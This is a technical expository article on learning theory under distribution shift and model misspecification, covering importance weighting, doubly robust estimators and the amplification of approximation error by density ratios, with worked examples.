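# Learning under distribution mismatch and model misspecification: theoretical limits

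## Training and test distributions, model classes and the errors between them

Statistical learning theory studies how accurately a procedure can predict from examples. The procedure, or learner, receives a finite sample of labeled inputs and returns a predictor, a function that assigns a label to any new input. Much of the theory assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample and that the set of functions from which the learner chooses contains the right one. In applications, both assumptions tend to fail together. For example, a hospital may fit a diagnostic formula to its own patients that only roughly approximates the disease, and another hospital with older patients may then adopt it.

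Theorists understand distribution mismatch and model misspecification fairly well separately. A mismatch between training and test distributions mostly means that learning requires more data, while a misspecified model class leaves a fixed error that even its best function would make. Together they can produce an error far larger than this fixed one that no amount of training data removes.

### Risk under two distributions

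The training distribution produces the learner's data. The test distribution is the one on which the learner's output counts. (Much of the literature calls them source and target.) Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $f^\star(x)$ for the average label at $x$. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss under a given distribution. With squared loss, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, define

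$$R_{\text{train}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(f(x)-f^\star(x))^2\big],\qquad R_{\text{test}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(f(x)-f^\star(x))^2\big].$$

Because the comparison is with $f^\star$ and not with the noisy label, a perfect predictor has risk zero.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a second hospital's patients may be older, but a given scan still points to the same diagnosis. The labelling rule can also change, which some authors call concept shift and others posterior drift. The same scan might then point to a different diagnosis, perhaps because the disease has changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a method for estimating how much of a drop in performance comes from each kind of shift, and applies it to a model that predicts employment.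 The method compares the model's error in the two populations only on inputs that occur in both.

A training distribution determines the labelling rule only on inputs it can produce, so all rules fit the training data equally well on other inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in labelling, the expected difference between the old and new rules, can therefore take arbitrary values when test inputs fall outside the training range. Training data cannot contradict the assumption that the labelling rule is unchanged on those inputs.

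The density ratio $w(x)$ is how many times likelier a point is under the test distribution than under the training distribution. Let $C$ be its largest value. Any average under the test distribution equals a training average weighted by $w$, and risk is never negative, so

$$R_{\text{test}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)(f(x)-f^\star(x))^2\big]\le C\,R_{\text{train}}(f).$$

Suppose patients over eighty make up 1% of the training distribution and 50% of the test distribution, and the two distributions agree within each age group. The density ratio is 50 for patients over eighty and about 0.5 for everyone else, so $C=50$.

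### Splitting the test error

The model class is the set of predictors the learner chooses from. It is well-specified if it contains $f^\star$ and misspecified otherwise. For example, the class of straight lines is misspecified when $f^\star$ is curved.

The standard learner, empirical risk minimisation, picks the member of the class with the lowest average loss on the training data. Call its choice from $n$ examples $\hat f_n$. Let $f_{\text{tr}}$ be the member with the lowest training risk and $f_{\text{te}}$ the member with the lowest test risk. Then

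$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f_n)=\underbrace{R_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{te}})}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{tr}})-R_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{te}})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}+\underbrace{R_{\text{test}}(\hat f_n)-R_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{tr}})}_{\text{statistical}}.$$

The approximation error remains even with the best model in the class, and more data cannot reduce it. The middle term is the additional error from optimising under the training distribution instead of the test distribution. It is never negative, and more training data does not reduce it because it compares the models a learner would find with unlimited data from each distribution. The statistical error comes from the finite sample and vanishes as $n$ grows, if the class is not too rich and has a single best fit to the training distribution.

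The split is not clean, because the shift also affects the statistical error. If one patient in a hundred is old, estimates for old patients are noisy. The split also assumes that the learner finds the minimiser. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, count imperfect search as a separate optimisation error, which most of the theory sets to zero.

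### A shift with the right model in the class

The function $f^\star$ has zero risk under both distributions. If the class contains it, the best fit to the training distribution also has zero training risk. By the inequality above, the test risk of that fit is at most $C\times 0 = 0$, so the middle term disappears.

The same holds for likelihoods. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives the short argument that the true conditional density has the highest expected log-likelihood at every input, so no reweighting of the inputs can give another density a higher one. The shift still increases the number of samples needed. For a finite class $\mathcal F$, the test risk of empirical risk minimisation is of order $C\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$. With $C=50$, it takes 50,000 examples to get the guarantee that 1,000 would give without a shift.

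Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a sharper bound for parametric models in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. Ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data, with no correction, has an excess test loss of order $\text{Tr}(I_{\text{test}}I_{\text{train}}^{-1})/n$, up to a logarithmic factor. Here $I$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely data from a distribution determine the parameters. Consider a linear regression on two uncorrelated inputs that both have mean square 1, except that the second has mean square 0.01 in training. The trace is $1+100=101$, against 2 with no shift, so the learner needs about fifty times the data. Ge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm improves on this rate by more than a constant factor, and they do not need the density ratio to be bounded.

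Outside parametric models, covariate shift can make a standard fit suboptimal or slow the rate of learning, even when the model class contains the truth. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, showed the first effect for the plain constrained fit in kernel regression, which fits smooth functions without a fixed number of parameters. The rate itself may slow when the training density can come arbitrarily close to zero where test inputs fall. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, relates the rate to an index of how much test mass lies where training data are thin. For a function of one variable with bounded slope, the squared error usually falls like $n^{-2/3}$, so halving it takes about 2.8 times the data. With an index of 1/3, the error still goes to zero, but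 only like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times the data.

### The wrong class without a shift

When the training and test distributions match, $f_{\text{tr}}$ and $f_{\text{te}}$ are the same model, so the middle term is zero. Learning theorists call this setting agnostic because the learner does not assume that the class contains the truth. The learner aims only to do about as well as the best model in the class.

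Learnability is almost fully understood for yes-or-no classification. The relevant size of a class is its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds on a line and 2 for intervals. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) presents the basic theorem that empirical risk minimisation succeeds in the agnostic setting exactly when $d$ is finite. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best member's error with probability at least $1-\delta$, a learner needs on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples. If the class contains a perfect classifier, the number of examples needed grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor.

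Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled how the two regimes join. Let $r=(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, which compares the size of the class with the size of the sample. If the best member has error rate $L^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ their learner has an error rate of at most

$$L^*+c\,\big(\sqrt{r\,L^*}+r\big),$$

and a matching lower bound shows that nothing better is possible, apart from the constant $c$. (Their proof gives a constant in the hundreds of millions, so the formula describes how error shrinks and is no guide to actual sample sizes.) The number in front of $L^*$ is exactly one. That number, the approximation factor, multiplies the best-in-class error in a learner's guarantee, and a factor of one means that the excess over the best member vanishes with data. Empirical risk minimisation also has a factor of one here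 but converges slightly more slowly. Hanneke (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that it loses a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/L^*)}$, as does every proper learner, meaning one whose output must belong to the model class.

### Both at once, and two meanings of a small error

Neither argument is enough when distribution mismatch and misspecification occur together. The density-ratio inequality still holds, but $R_{\text{train}}$ now tends to the best training risk in the class instead of zero, and the inequality multiplies that risk by $C$. The agnostic argument still guarantees convergence to the best training risk, but the model that achieves it may not be the best for the test distribution. For empirical risk minimisation, the factor $C$ can be a real effect rather than an artefact of the proof, which Amortila and colleagues named misspecification amplification.

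The worst-case test risk of a nearly correct model class depends on whether "nearly correct" means a small error on every input or a small average error on the training distribution. In the example with two age groups, 1% of training patients and 50% of test patients are over eighty. One predictor is off by 0.1 for every patient, and another is exact for the young and off by 1 for the old. Both have training risk 0.01, since $0.1^2=0.01$ and $0.01\times 1^2=0.01$. On the test distribution, the first predictor still has risk 0.01, but the second has risk $0.5\times 1^2=0.5$. This is fifty times its training risk, the largest increase this shift allows.

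Both predictors have small average approximation error under the training distribution, but only the evenly wrong one has small pointwise error, meaning small error at every input. If some member of the class is within $\varepsilon$ of $f^\star$ everywhere, its risk is at most $\varepsilon^2$ under every distribution, so the class contains a good model for any test distribution and the only difficulty is selecting it. Small average error under the training distribution does not guarantee that such a model exists. If the class contains only the unevenly wrong predictor, every proper learner has a test risk of 0.5.

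Amortila and colleagues adopt the pointwise condition for this reason, and also because approximation results for neural networks usually take that form. It is still a strong assumption, and it is hard to confirm where training data are sparse, which is where a distribution shift causes errors.

### What the learner has from the test distribution

In the most restrictive setting, the learner has no data from the test distribution. Amortila and colleagues let an adversary choose that distribution, requiring only that the density ratio between the test and training distributions is bounded and that $f^\star$ stays the same. Chen and Xia follow the common usage, calling work without test data "domain generalisation" and work with test data "domain adaptation".

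With unlabelled test inputs, a learner can estimate the ratio of test to training density and weight each training example by it, so that the weighted training loss matches the test risk on average. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews earlier work on parametric models, which found this correction necessary if the model class is misspecified and unnecessary otherwise. But the ratio can be very large, and then a few examples dominate the fit. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, avoid estimating this ratio. Their method fits a sum $f+b$ to the labelled training data, penalises $b$ on the unlabelled test inputs, and keeps only $f$. With unlimited data and flexible enough $b$, this amounts to minimising test error with each point weighted by $p/(p+\lambda q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the training and test densities and $\lambda$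 sets the strength of the penalty. The weight never exceeds one, which keeps the method stable, but it is zero wherever the training density is zero, so the objective ignores errors there.

A few labelled test examples help more directly. Zamolodtchikov's theory covers learning from $n$ training examples together with $m$ labelled test examples. In many cases the achievable rate is the same as using only the better sample, but in some, using both gives a better rate than using either alone.

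The most generous form of access is interaction, which matters most when the learner's output is a rule for acting.

### Policies and the states they reach

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions whose length $H$ is called the horizon. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate an expert by supervised learning, with the expert's recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The training distribution therefore consists of states that the expert visited, while the test distribution consists of states that the learned policy visits, which depend on its own actions. If a cloned driving policy steers slightly too far left, its next view of the road may be one that the recordings don't contain. If the policy leaves the expert's path with probability 1% at each step, the chance that it has left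 by step 100 is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Mistakes off the path can lead to further mistakes, a problem known as compounding errors.

The learner's own policy partly causes the shift, so the density ratio cannot be written down before training. Misspecification here means that the policy class does not contain the expert's policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of human drivers, who can read hand gestures at an intersection that an autonomous car may not recognise. An offline learner has only fixed recordings of the expert, but an interactive learner can run its policy in the environment or query the expert to gather data from the states it will meet.

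### What a negative result rules out

A proof of failure may apply to one algorithm, all fast algorithms or all algorithms, and readers can easily overestimate its scope. The amplification result for empirical risk minimisation concerns that one algorithm. In the same setting, Amortila and colleagues construct another method, disagreement-based regression, whose test risk with unlimited data is at most 17 times the squared pointwise error, whatever the density ratio.

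Amortila and colleagues' method does not appear practical to run, because its objective is neither smooth nor convex. This regression problem may therefore have a computational limit, where the data suffice but no fast procedure can exploit them. Establishing such a limit would require a proof that no fast procedure exists, whereas Amortila and colleagues report only that they have not found a fast procedure.

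The information in the training data limits every learner, however long it computes, because different truths can generate the same data. Suppose the training distribution never produces patients over eighty, and their true label is 0 in one possible world and 1 in another. The learner sees the same data in both worlds, so it must make the same prediction $v$, and its squared error, $v^2$ in one world and $(1-v)^2$ in the other, is at least 1/4 in one of them. Data can also be insufficient when the training and test distributions are the same. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if a class can label some set of $2m$ points in every possible way, then for any learner with $m$ examples there is a distribution on which some member of the class is perfect but, with probability at least 1/7 over the sample, the learner's error rate is at least 1/8. When the VC dimension is finite, a large enough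 sample solves this second problem, but it still gives no information about the labels of patients over eighty.

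## The best model in a class depends on the test distribution

With unlimited training data, a learner whose class omits the truth settles on the member closest to the truth under the training distribution. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, analysed this for maximum likelihood. The estimate still converges to a definite limit, though the limit may differ from the true value of whatever quantity the statistician wanted to know. Write $p(\cdot\mid x)$ for the true distribution of the label at $x$ and $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ for the model's. The limit is

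$$\theta_{\text{train}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they agree. Statisticians call $\theta_{\text{train}}$ the pseudo-true parameter. In regression with squared loss it corresponds to $f_{\text{tr}}$, the member of the class with the lowest training risk.

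The expectation is taken over inputs, so in a misspecified class the limit can change with the input distribution. Fitting some inputs better usually means fitting others worse, and the best compromise depends on how common each input is.

### A line fitted to a parabola

Suppose the true function is $f^\star(x)=x^2$ and the class consists of straight lines. Training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$. Test inputs lie in the same interval but have density $2x$, so values near 1 are twice as common as in training and values near 0 are rare.

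The slope of the best line is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Under the training distribution, the covariance and variance are both $1/12$, so the best line is $x-\tfrac16$. Its mean squared error is $1/180$ under the training distribution, and the same under the test distribution because the squared error is symmetric about the midpoint. Under the test distribution, the covariance is $1/15$ and the variance is $1/18$, so the best line is $1.2x-0.3$, with test error $1/300$. The difference between the two lines' test errors, $1/450$, is due to the shift and is 40% of the first line's test error.

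Validation on held-out training data would not reveal it, because the line $1.2x-0.3$ has error $1/100$ under the training distribution, nearly twice that of its rival. If the class also contained quadratics, $x^2$ would be the best model under both distributions, with zero error.

### Weighting the training examples

Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by the density ratio $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the training and test densities. Let $\ell_f(x)$ be the average loss of predictor $f$ at input $x$. Covariate shift leaves $\ell_f$ unchanged, so

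$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell_f(x)]=\int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell_f(x)\,dx=\int q(x)\,\ell_f(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell_f(x)].$$

The minimiser of the weighted training loss therefore converges to the best model for the test distribution. In the example, $w(x)=2x$ and a weighted fit to uniform data converges to $1.2x-0.3$. The cancellation requires $p(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$.

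Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, pioneered this correction in statistics. As Ge and colleagues recount, Shimodaira also showed that when the model is well-specified, the unweighted fit is the most precise of all weighted-likelihood fits in large samples.

### What the weights cost

The cost comes from the spread of the weights, which Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), quantified for a learner that knows them exactly. Under the training distribution the weights have mean 1. Let $d_2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]$ be their second moment, so that their variance is $d_2-1$. For a fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, weights no larger than $C$ and $n$ examples, the true test loss exceeds the weighted training loss by at most

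$$\frac{2C\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The second term usually dominates, and it depends on the data only through $n/d_2$, which acts as an effective sample size.

For the line and the parabola, $d_2=4/3$, so the effective sample size is three quarters of the nominal size. In the hospital example from the previous section, the weights are 50 for patients over eighty and about 0.5 for everyone else. This gives $d_2\approx 25$, so 10,000 patients have an effective sample size of about 400. At 95% confidence the bound allows a gap of 0.13, compared with 0.025 with no shift. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the class contains a predictor with loss 1 everywhere, then in large enough samples some member's weighted loss differs from its true loss by at least $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/(4n)}$, with a small probability that does not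 shrink as $n$ grows.

Unbounded weights can be much worse. Suppose training and test inputs are both normal with mean zero, but with standard deviations 1 and 10. The most extreme of $n$ training points lies near $\sqrt{2\log n}$, and Cortes and colleagues calculate that its weight is of order $n^{0.99}$. The fit then depends on only a few points. For normal distributions, $d_2$ is finite only if the ratio of training to test standard deviation exceeds about 0.71. In their simulation, a two-dimensional classification task with a misspecified class of linear boundaries, the weighted learner converged fairly quickly when this ratio was 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples.

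Practitioners often cap the largest weights, which lowers the variance but moves the target back towards the training distribution. In the same simulation, at ratio 0.75, capping the top 1% of weights increased the error. Averaging the weights within quantiles sped up convergence. This is one synthetic task, but it fits the general point that large weights may carry the information about the test distribution.

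### When the correction repays its cost

Ge and colleagues, whose result on well-specified models favours plain maximum likelihood, reach a different verdict when the truth lies outside the class. They show that unweighted maximum likelihood can then converge to the wrong model while the weighted version converges to the right one. Their bound on the weighted estimator's excess test loss is of order $\text{Tr}(G_wH_w^{-1})/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, with

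$$G_w=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w^2\,\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^{\top}\big],\qquad H_w=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\nabla^2\ell\big],$$

both evaluated at the best parameter for the test distribution. $G_w$ describes the noise in the weighted gradient, and the squared weight in it is the source of the extra variance. $H_w$ describes how sharply the test loss rises away from its minimum. Unlike the result for unweighted likelihood, this bound requires a bounded density ratio.

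The case for weighting is also less complete than the case against it. Ge and colleagues' lower bound for well-specified models holds for any pair of distributions that meets their regularity conditions. For misspecified models, they prove only that one can construct a problem in which no algorithm beats weighting by more than a constant factor.

For the parabola, we can calculate how much data justifies the correction. We add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels and consider a compromise that weights each example by the square root of the density ratio. The last column below gives the factor that multiplies $\sigma^2/n$ in the leading-order error from the noise.

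| Weight on each example | Limiting line | Test error with unlimited data | Noise factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x-0.167$ | 0.0056 | 2.00 |
| $\sqrt{w(x)}$ | $1.11x-0.238$ | 0.0038 | 2.13 |
| $w(x)$ | $1.2x-0.3$ | 0.0033 | 2.40 |

Square-root weights remove 80% of the shift's effect and add a third as much noise as full weights do. With $\sigma^2=1$, the unweighted fit has the lowest expected test error up to roughly 75 examples, square-root weights from there to about 600, and full weights beyond that. If the true function were linear, the first column of errors would be zero throughout, and full weighting would only waste a sixth of the data.

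A learner does not know these crossing points in advance. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) therefore fit least-squares models weighted by the estimated ratio raised to different exponents, from 0 to 1, and average them in proportions chosen from the data. Under misspecification, the average does as well asymptotically as the best fixed mixture of the same candidates. Because the guarantee is relative to these candidates, averaging is not guaranteed to correct errors in the estimated ratio used to fit them.

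Another way to reduce the variance is to discard variation in the weights that is irrelevant to the label. If two hospitals differ in their patients' postcodes and postcodes do not matter for the diagnosis, weighting by postcode only adds noise. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes the weights on a reduced representation of the input. It gives a condition under which, for a suitable fixed representation and a fixed class, misspecified or not, these weights yield a strictly lower expected test risk than weights on the full input once the sample is large enough.

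### Estimated weights and a second safeguard

So far the weights have been exact, but in practice a learner has to estimate them from unlabelled test inputs. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, analyse a direct method. For any function $g$, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w\,g]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[g]$, so that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(g-w)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[g^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[g]+\text{constant}.$$

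The right-hand side involves only averages that we can estimate from the two samples, so minimising it over $g$ lets us estimate $w$ without estimating either density.

Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, use a classifier for the same purpose when filling in missing entries of a table. Rows that contain a given entry serve as training data, and rows that lack it serve as test data. If missingness depends only on the recorded variables, this is covariate shift. They fit a logistic regression for the probability $\eta$ that the entry is present and weight each complete row by $(1-\eta)/\eta$. They also clip the weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles and choose an exponent by cross-validation. With these precautions, the correction reduced root-mean-square error by an average of 3% in simulations.

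If the estimated weights $\hat w$ are wrong, the fit converges to the best model for a distribution with density proportional to $\hat w(x)p(x)$, which may differ from both the training and test distributions. For losses between 0 and 1, the resulting bias in any predictor's estimated test loss is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}|\hat w-w|$.

A doubly robust estimator adds a preliminary regression model $g$, fitted separately, as insurance against bad weights. With $n$ labelled training examples and $m$ unlabelled test inputs $x'_j$, it chooses $f$ to minimise

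$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(x_i)\Big[(y_i-f(x_i))^2-(g(x_i)-f(x_i))^2\Big]+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(g(x'_j)-f(x'_j)\big)^2.$$

If the weights are correct, the two terms containing $g$ cancel on average and leave ordinary importance weighting. If instead $g=f^\star$, the bracket averages to the label noise, which does not depend on $f$, and the last sum estimates the test risk directly. Lee and Ma (2025) prove the first finite-sample bounds for this method in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*. The leading bias is at most four times the product of the root-mean-square errors of $\hat w$ and $g$ under the training distribution. If both errors shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, while the corresponding bound for ordinary importance weighting still contains the slower $n^{-1/4}$ term.

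Lee and Ma assume that the class contains $f^\star$, so their theorem does not cover the combination of shift and misspecification. The cancellation itself does not need that assumption. Apart from a constant, the expected objective differs from the test risk by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat w-w)(f^\star-g)(f^\star+g-2f)\big],$$

which vanishes when either $\hat w$ or $g$ is exact, whatever the class. For the parabola, a preliminary quadratic fit would lead the method to $1.2x-0.3$ even with poor weights. But a learner with an accurate quadratic could simply use it. The method is most useful when the final model has to be simple for other reasons, for instance because doctors must be able to compute a score by hand.

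### Classes that come arbitrarily close to the truth

Even the best straight line misses the parabola by a fixed amount, but many flexible classes that omit the true function still contain functions arbitrarily close to it, on average over the test distribution. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, study weighted kernel methods in this situation. Their class consists of functions of a certain smoothness, and the true function may be rougher. A number $r$ measures the true function's smoothness relative to the class. The true function is in the class when $r\ge 1/2$ and may be outside it when $r<1/2$.

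Here misspecification slows learning but leaves no permanent error. With a bounded density ratio and $r$ not too small, the squared test error falls like $n^{-2r/(2r+1/\beta)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a smaller class. With $\beta=2$, the error falls like $n^{-2/3}$ at $r=1/2$. At $r=0.3$, where the target is outside the class, it falls like $n^{-6/11}$, so halving the error takes 3.6 times the data instead of 2.8 times. The general rate is minimax, meaning that no learner has a better worst-case rate even without a shift, so a bounded shift affects only the constant.

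When the ratio is unbounded, Liu and Guo obtain nearly the same rates for some kernels, provided every moment of the ratio is finite. For other kernels, they cap the weights at a level that rises with $n$. This is nearly optimal when the truth is inside the class. When the truth is outside the class, their guaranteed rate is slower, and they leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

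With a flexible enough class, weighting may be unnecessary. Xu and colleagues consider density ratios that are unbounded but rarely large, such as $w(x)=x$ when training inputs are exponentially distributed. Ratios above a multiple of $\log n$ are then so rare that they hardly affect the average, and the test error of an unweighted fit is at most about $\log n$ times its training error. If the training error vanishes at a polynomial rate, so does the test error. In their simulations, the unweighted fit could outperform corrected fits that used the true ratio. The argument does not help when a line is fitted to a parabola, because the training error levels off at $1/180$ while the $\log n$ factor keeps growing.

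### Where the training data run out

Even accurate importance weights cannot make up for a lack of overlap between the training and test inputs. If the training inputs are still uniform on $[0,1]$ but the test inputs are uniform on $[1,2]$, the line $x-\tfrac16$ has test error $241/180$, or about 1.34. This is 241 times the error of the best line for $[1,2]$, $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$. Importance weighting is undefined here because the density ratio is infinite on the test inputs and zero on the training inputs.

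Reweighting the training data cannot fix this either. Any weighted least-squares line fitted to points on the parabola must cross it twice within the range of those points, since otherwise a shift or a tilt would improve the fit. Its slope therefore cannot exceed 2. The best weighting puts almost all the weight near $x=1$. The fitted line then approaches the tangent $2x-1$, whose test error of $1/5$ is still 36 times that of the best line. A class that includes quadratics would extrapolate perfectly, but only because the true function happens to follow the same parabola beyond the training range, which the training data cannot confirm.

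*Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) studies how to estimate the average label under the test distribution, which is easier than learning a whole function. Its lower bound shows that if the overlap between the training and test distributions is sufficiently poor, smoothness cannot compensate for it, however many bounded derivatives the true function has.

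The index of overlap that Zamolodtchikov uses is the value of $\gamma$ above which the average of $p(x)^{-\gamma}$ over test inputs is infinite, where $p$ is the training density. The theory also shows how much a few labels from the test distribution can reduce the error. Suppose the index is $1/3$, as in the earlier case, and the corresponding index of the test density with itself is $5/6$. A million training examples alone then give a squared error of order $(10^6)^{-1/3}$, or 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. A thousand labelled test examples alone also give 0.01. With both samples, the rate is $n^{-1/9}m^{-5/9}$, where $m$ is now the number of labelled test examples, and the error is about 0.005.

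## How a density ratio multiplies approximation error

Importance weighting helps a learner find the best model for the test distribution, but it requires some information about that distribution. Amortila and colleagues study what a learner can guarantee without any such information, when an adversary may pick any test distribution with the same $f^\star$ and a density ratio of at most $C$.

The model class $\mathcal F$ is finite but otherwise arbitrary, and labels and predictions lie between $-1$ and $1$. The class may not contain $f^\star$, but it contains a model $\bar f$ with pointwise error at most $\varepsilon$. The test risk of $\bar f$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon^2$ no matter what the adversary does.

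### The guarantee for ordinary regression

Empirical risk minimisation with squared loss does well on the training distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its choice satisfies

$$R_{\text{train}}(\hat f_n)\le 3\varepsilon^2+\frac{56\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The proof compares each candidate's loss with that of $\bar f$ on the same examples. The variance of the difference between the two losses is at most eight times the candidate's excess risk over $\bar f$, plus $16\varepsilon^2$, so the comparison has little noise when the candidate is nearly as good as $\bar f$. This makes the last term shrink like $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$.

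The density-ratio inequality then multiplies everything by $C$, which gives a test risk of order

$$C\varepsilon^2+C\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

No method can improve the second term by more than a constant factor for classes this general. The first term does not shrink with data. As the sample size goes to infinity, the constant 3 falls to 1, because the fit then has a training risk no higher than that of $\bar f$, and the bound on the test risk becomes $C\varepsilon^2$. The class contains a model with test risk $\varepsilon^2$, which raises the question of whether the factor $C$ comes from a loose proof.

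### Two models with the same training error

Amortila and colleagues show that the factor is real, with a class of only two models. Training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and each label is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, so $f^\star(x)=1/2$ everywhere. The test inputs are uniform on the short interval $[0,1/C]$. The good model $\bar f$ predicts $1/2+\varepsilon$ at every input. The bad model $f_{\text{bad}}$ predicts $1/2+b$ on the short interval and exactly $1/2$ elsewhere. Their risks are

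$$R_{\text{train}}(\bar f)=R_{\text{test}}(\bar f)=\varepsilon^2,\qquad R_{\text{train}}(f_{\text{bad}})=\frac{b^2}{C},\qquad R_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{bad}})=b^2.$$

With unlimited data, ordinary regression picks the bad model whenever $b<\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$. Its test risk can therefore come as close to $C\varepsilon^2$ as one likes. (The construction requires $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon\le 1/2$, which keeps the predictions below 1.)

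Take $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $C=100$, so that the short interval holds 1% of the training inputs. If $b=0.5$, both models have a training risk of 0.0025, but the test risk is 0.25 for the bad model and 0.0025 for the good one. Lowering $b$ to 0.499 gives the bad model the lower training risk, yet its test risk is still 0.249. Only 0.0025 of that test risk is approximation error, and the rest comes from the shift.

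The failure occurs even when one model is clearly better on the training distribution. With $b=0.4$, the bad model has a training risk of 0.0016, against 0.0025 for the good one, but its test risk is 0.16. More data then makes ordinary regression more likely to pick the bad model. A normal approximation suggests that it does so about two-thirds of the time with 1,000 examples and about 95% of the time with 13,000.

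Some other standard methods also fail here, including Audibert's star algorithm, which can average two members of the class. Such averaging often helps when the class is misspecified. With $b=\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, the algorithm weights the two models equally, and the test risk is $\tfrac14(\sqrt C+1)^2\varepsilon^2$. For $C=100$ this is 0.076, which is better than 0.25, but the risk still grows in proportion to $C$ when the shift is large.

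Minimising the largest error on any training example can select the wrong function, even though $\bar f$ is close to the truth everywhere, because the learner sees noisy labels and not $f^\star$. Suppose there is a single input whose label is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and the candidates are the constants 1/4 and 1/2. Once both labels have appeared, the largest error is 3/4 for the correct constant, 1/4, and 1/2 for the constant 1/2, so the method chooses 1/2.

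### Comparing models only where they disagree

The bad model has lower training error than $\bar f$ because it is slightly more accurate on 99% of the training inputs, and these small gains outweigh its large error on the other 1%. If the learner could ignore the inputs where the bad model is more accurate, it would choose correctly. It cannot identify those inputs directly because it knows neither $f^\star$ nor which member of the class is $\bar f$.

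Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which gets around both gaps. To avoid needing $f^\star$, the method keeps only the inputs where a candidate $f$ differs from $\bar f$ by at least a threshold $\tau$. If $\tau\ge2\varepsilon$, $f$ is at least $\tau-\varepsilon\ge\varepsilon$ away from the truth on those inputs, so it is no more accurate than $\bar f$ there. On the discarded inputs, $f$ is less than $\tau+\varepsilon$ away from the truth, which is acceptable when $\tau$ is a small multiple of $\varepsilon$.

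To do without $\bar f$, the method compares $f$ with every member $g$ of the class and judges it by the worst comparison. Let $W_{f,g}(x)$ be 1 if $|f(x)-g(x)|\ge\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The method returns

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W_{f,g}(x_i)\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

Subtracting the loss of $g$ matters because each pair of models selects a different set of inputs, and labels may be noisier on some sets than on others. Without the subtraction, a candidate could look bad merely because it was compared on inputs with noisy labels.

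In the example with $b=0.5$, set $\tau=3\varepsilon=0.15$. The filter discards most inputs, where the two models differ by 0.05, and keeps the short interval, where they differ by 0.45. With unlimited data, the bad model's comparison with $\bar f$ is $0.01\times(0.25-0.0025)\approx0.0025$. The worst comparison for $\bar f$ is with itself, which gives zero, so the method selects $\bar f$.

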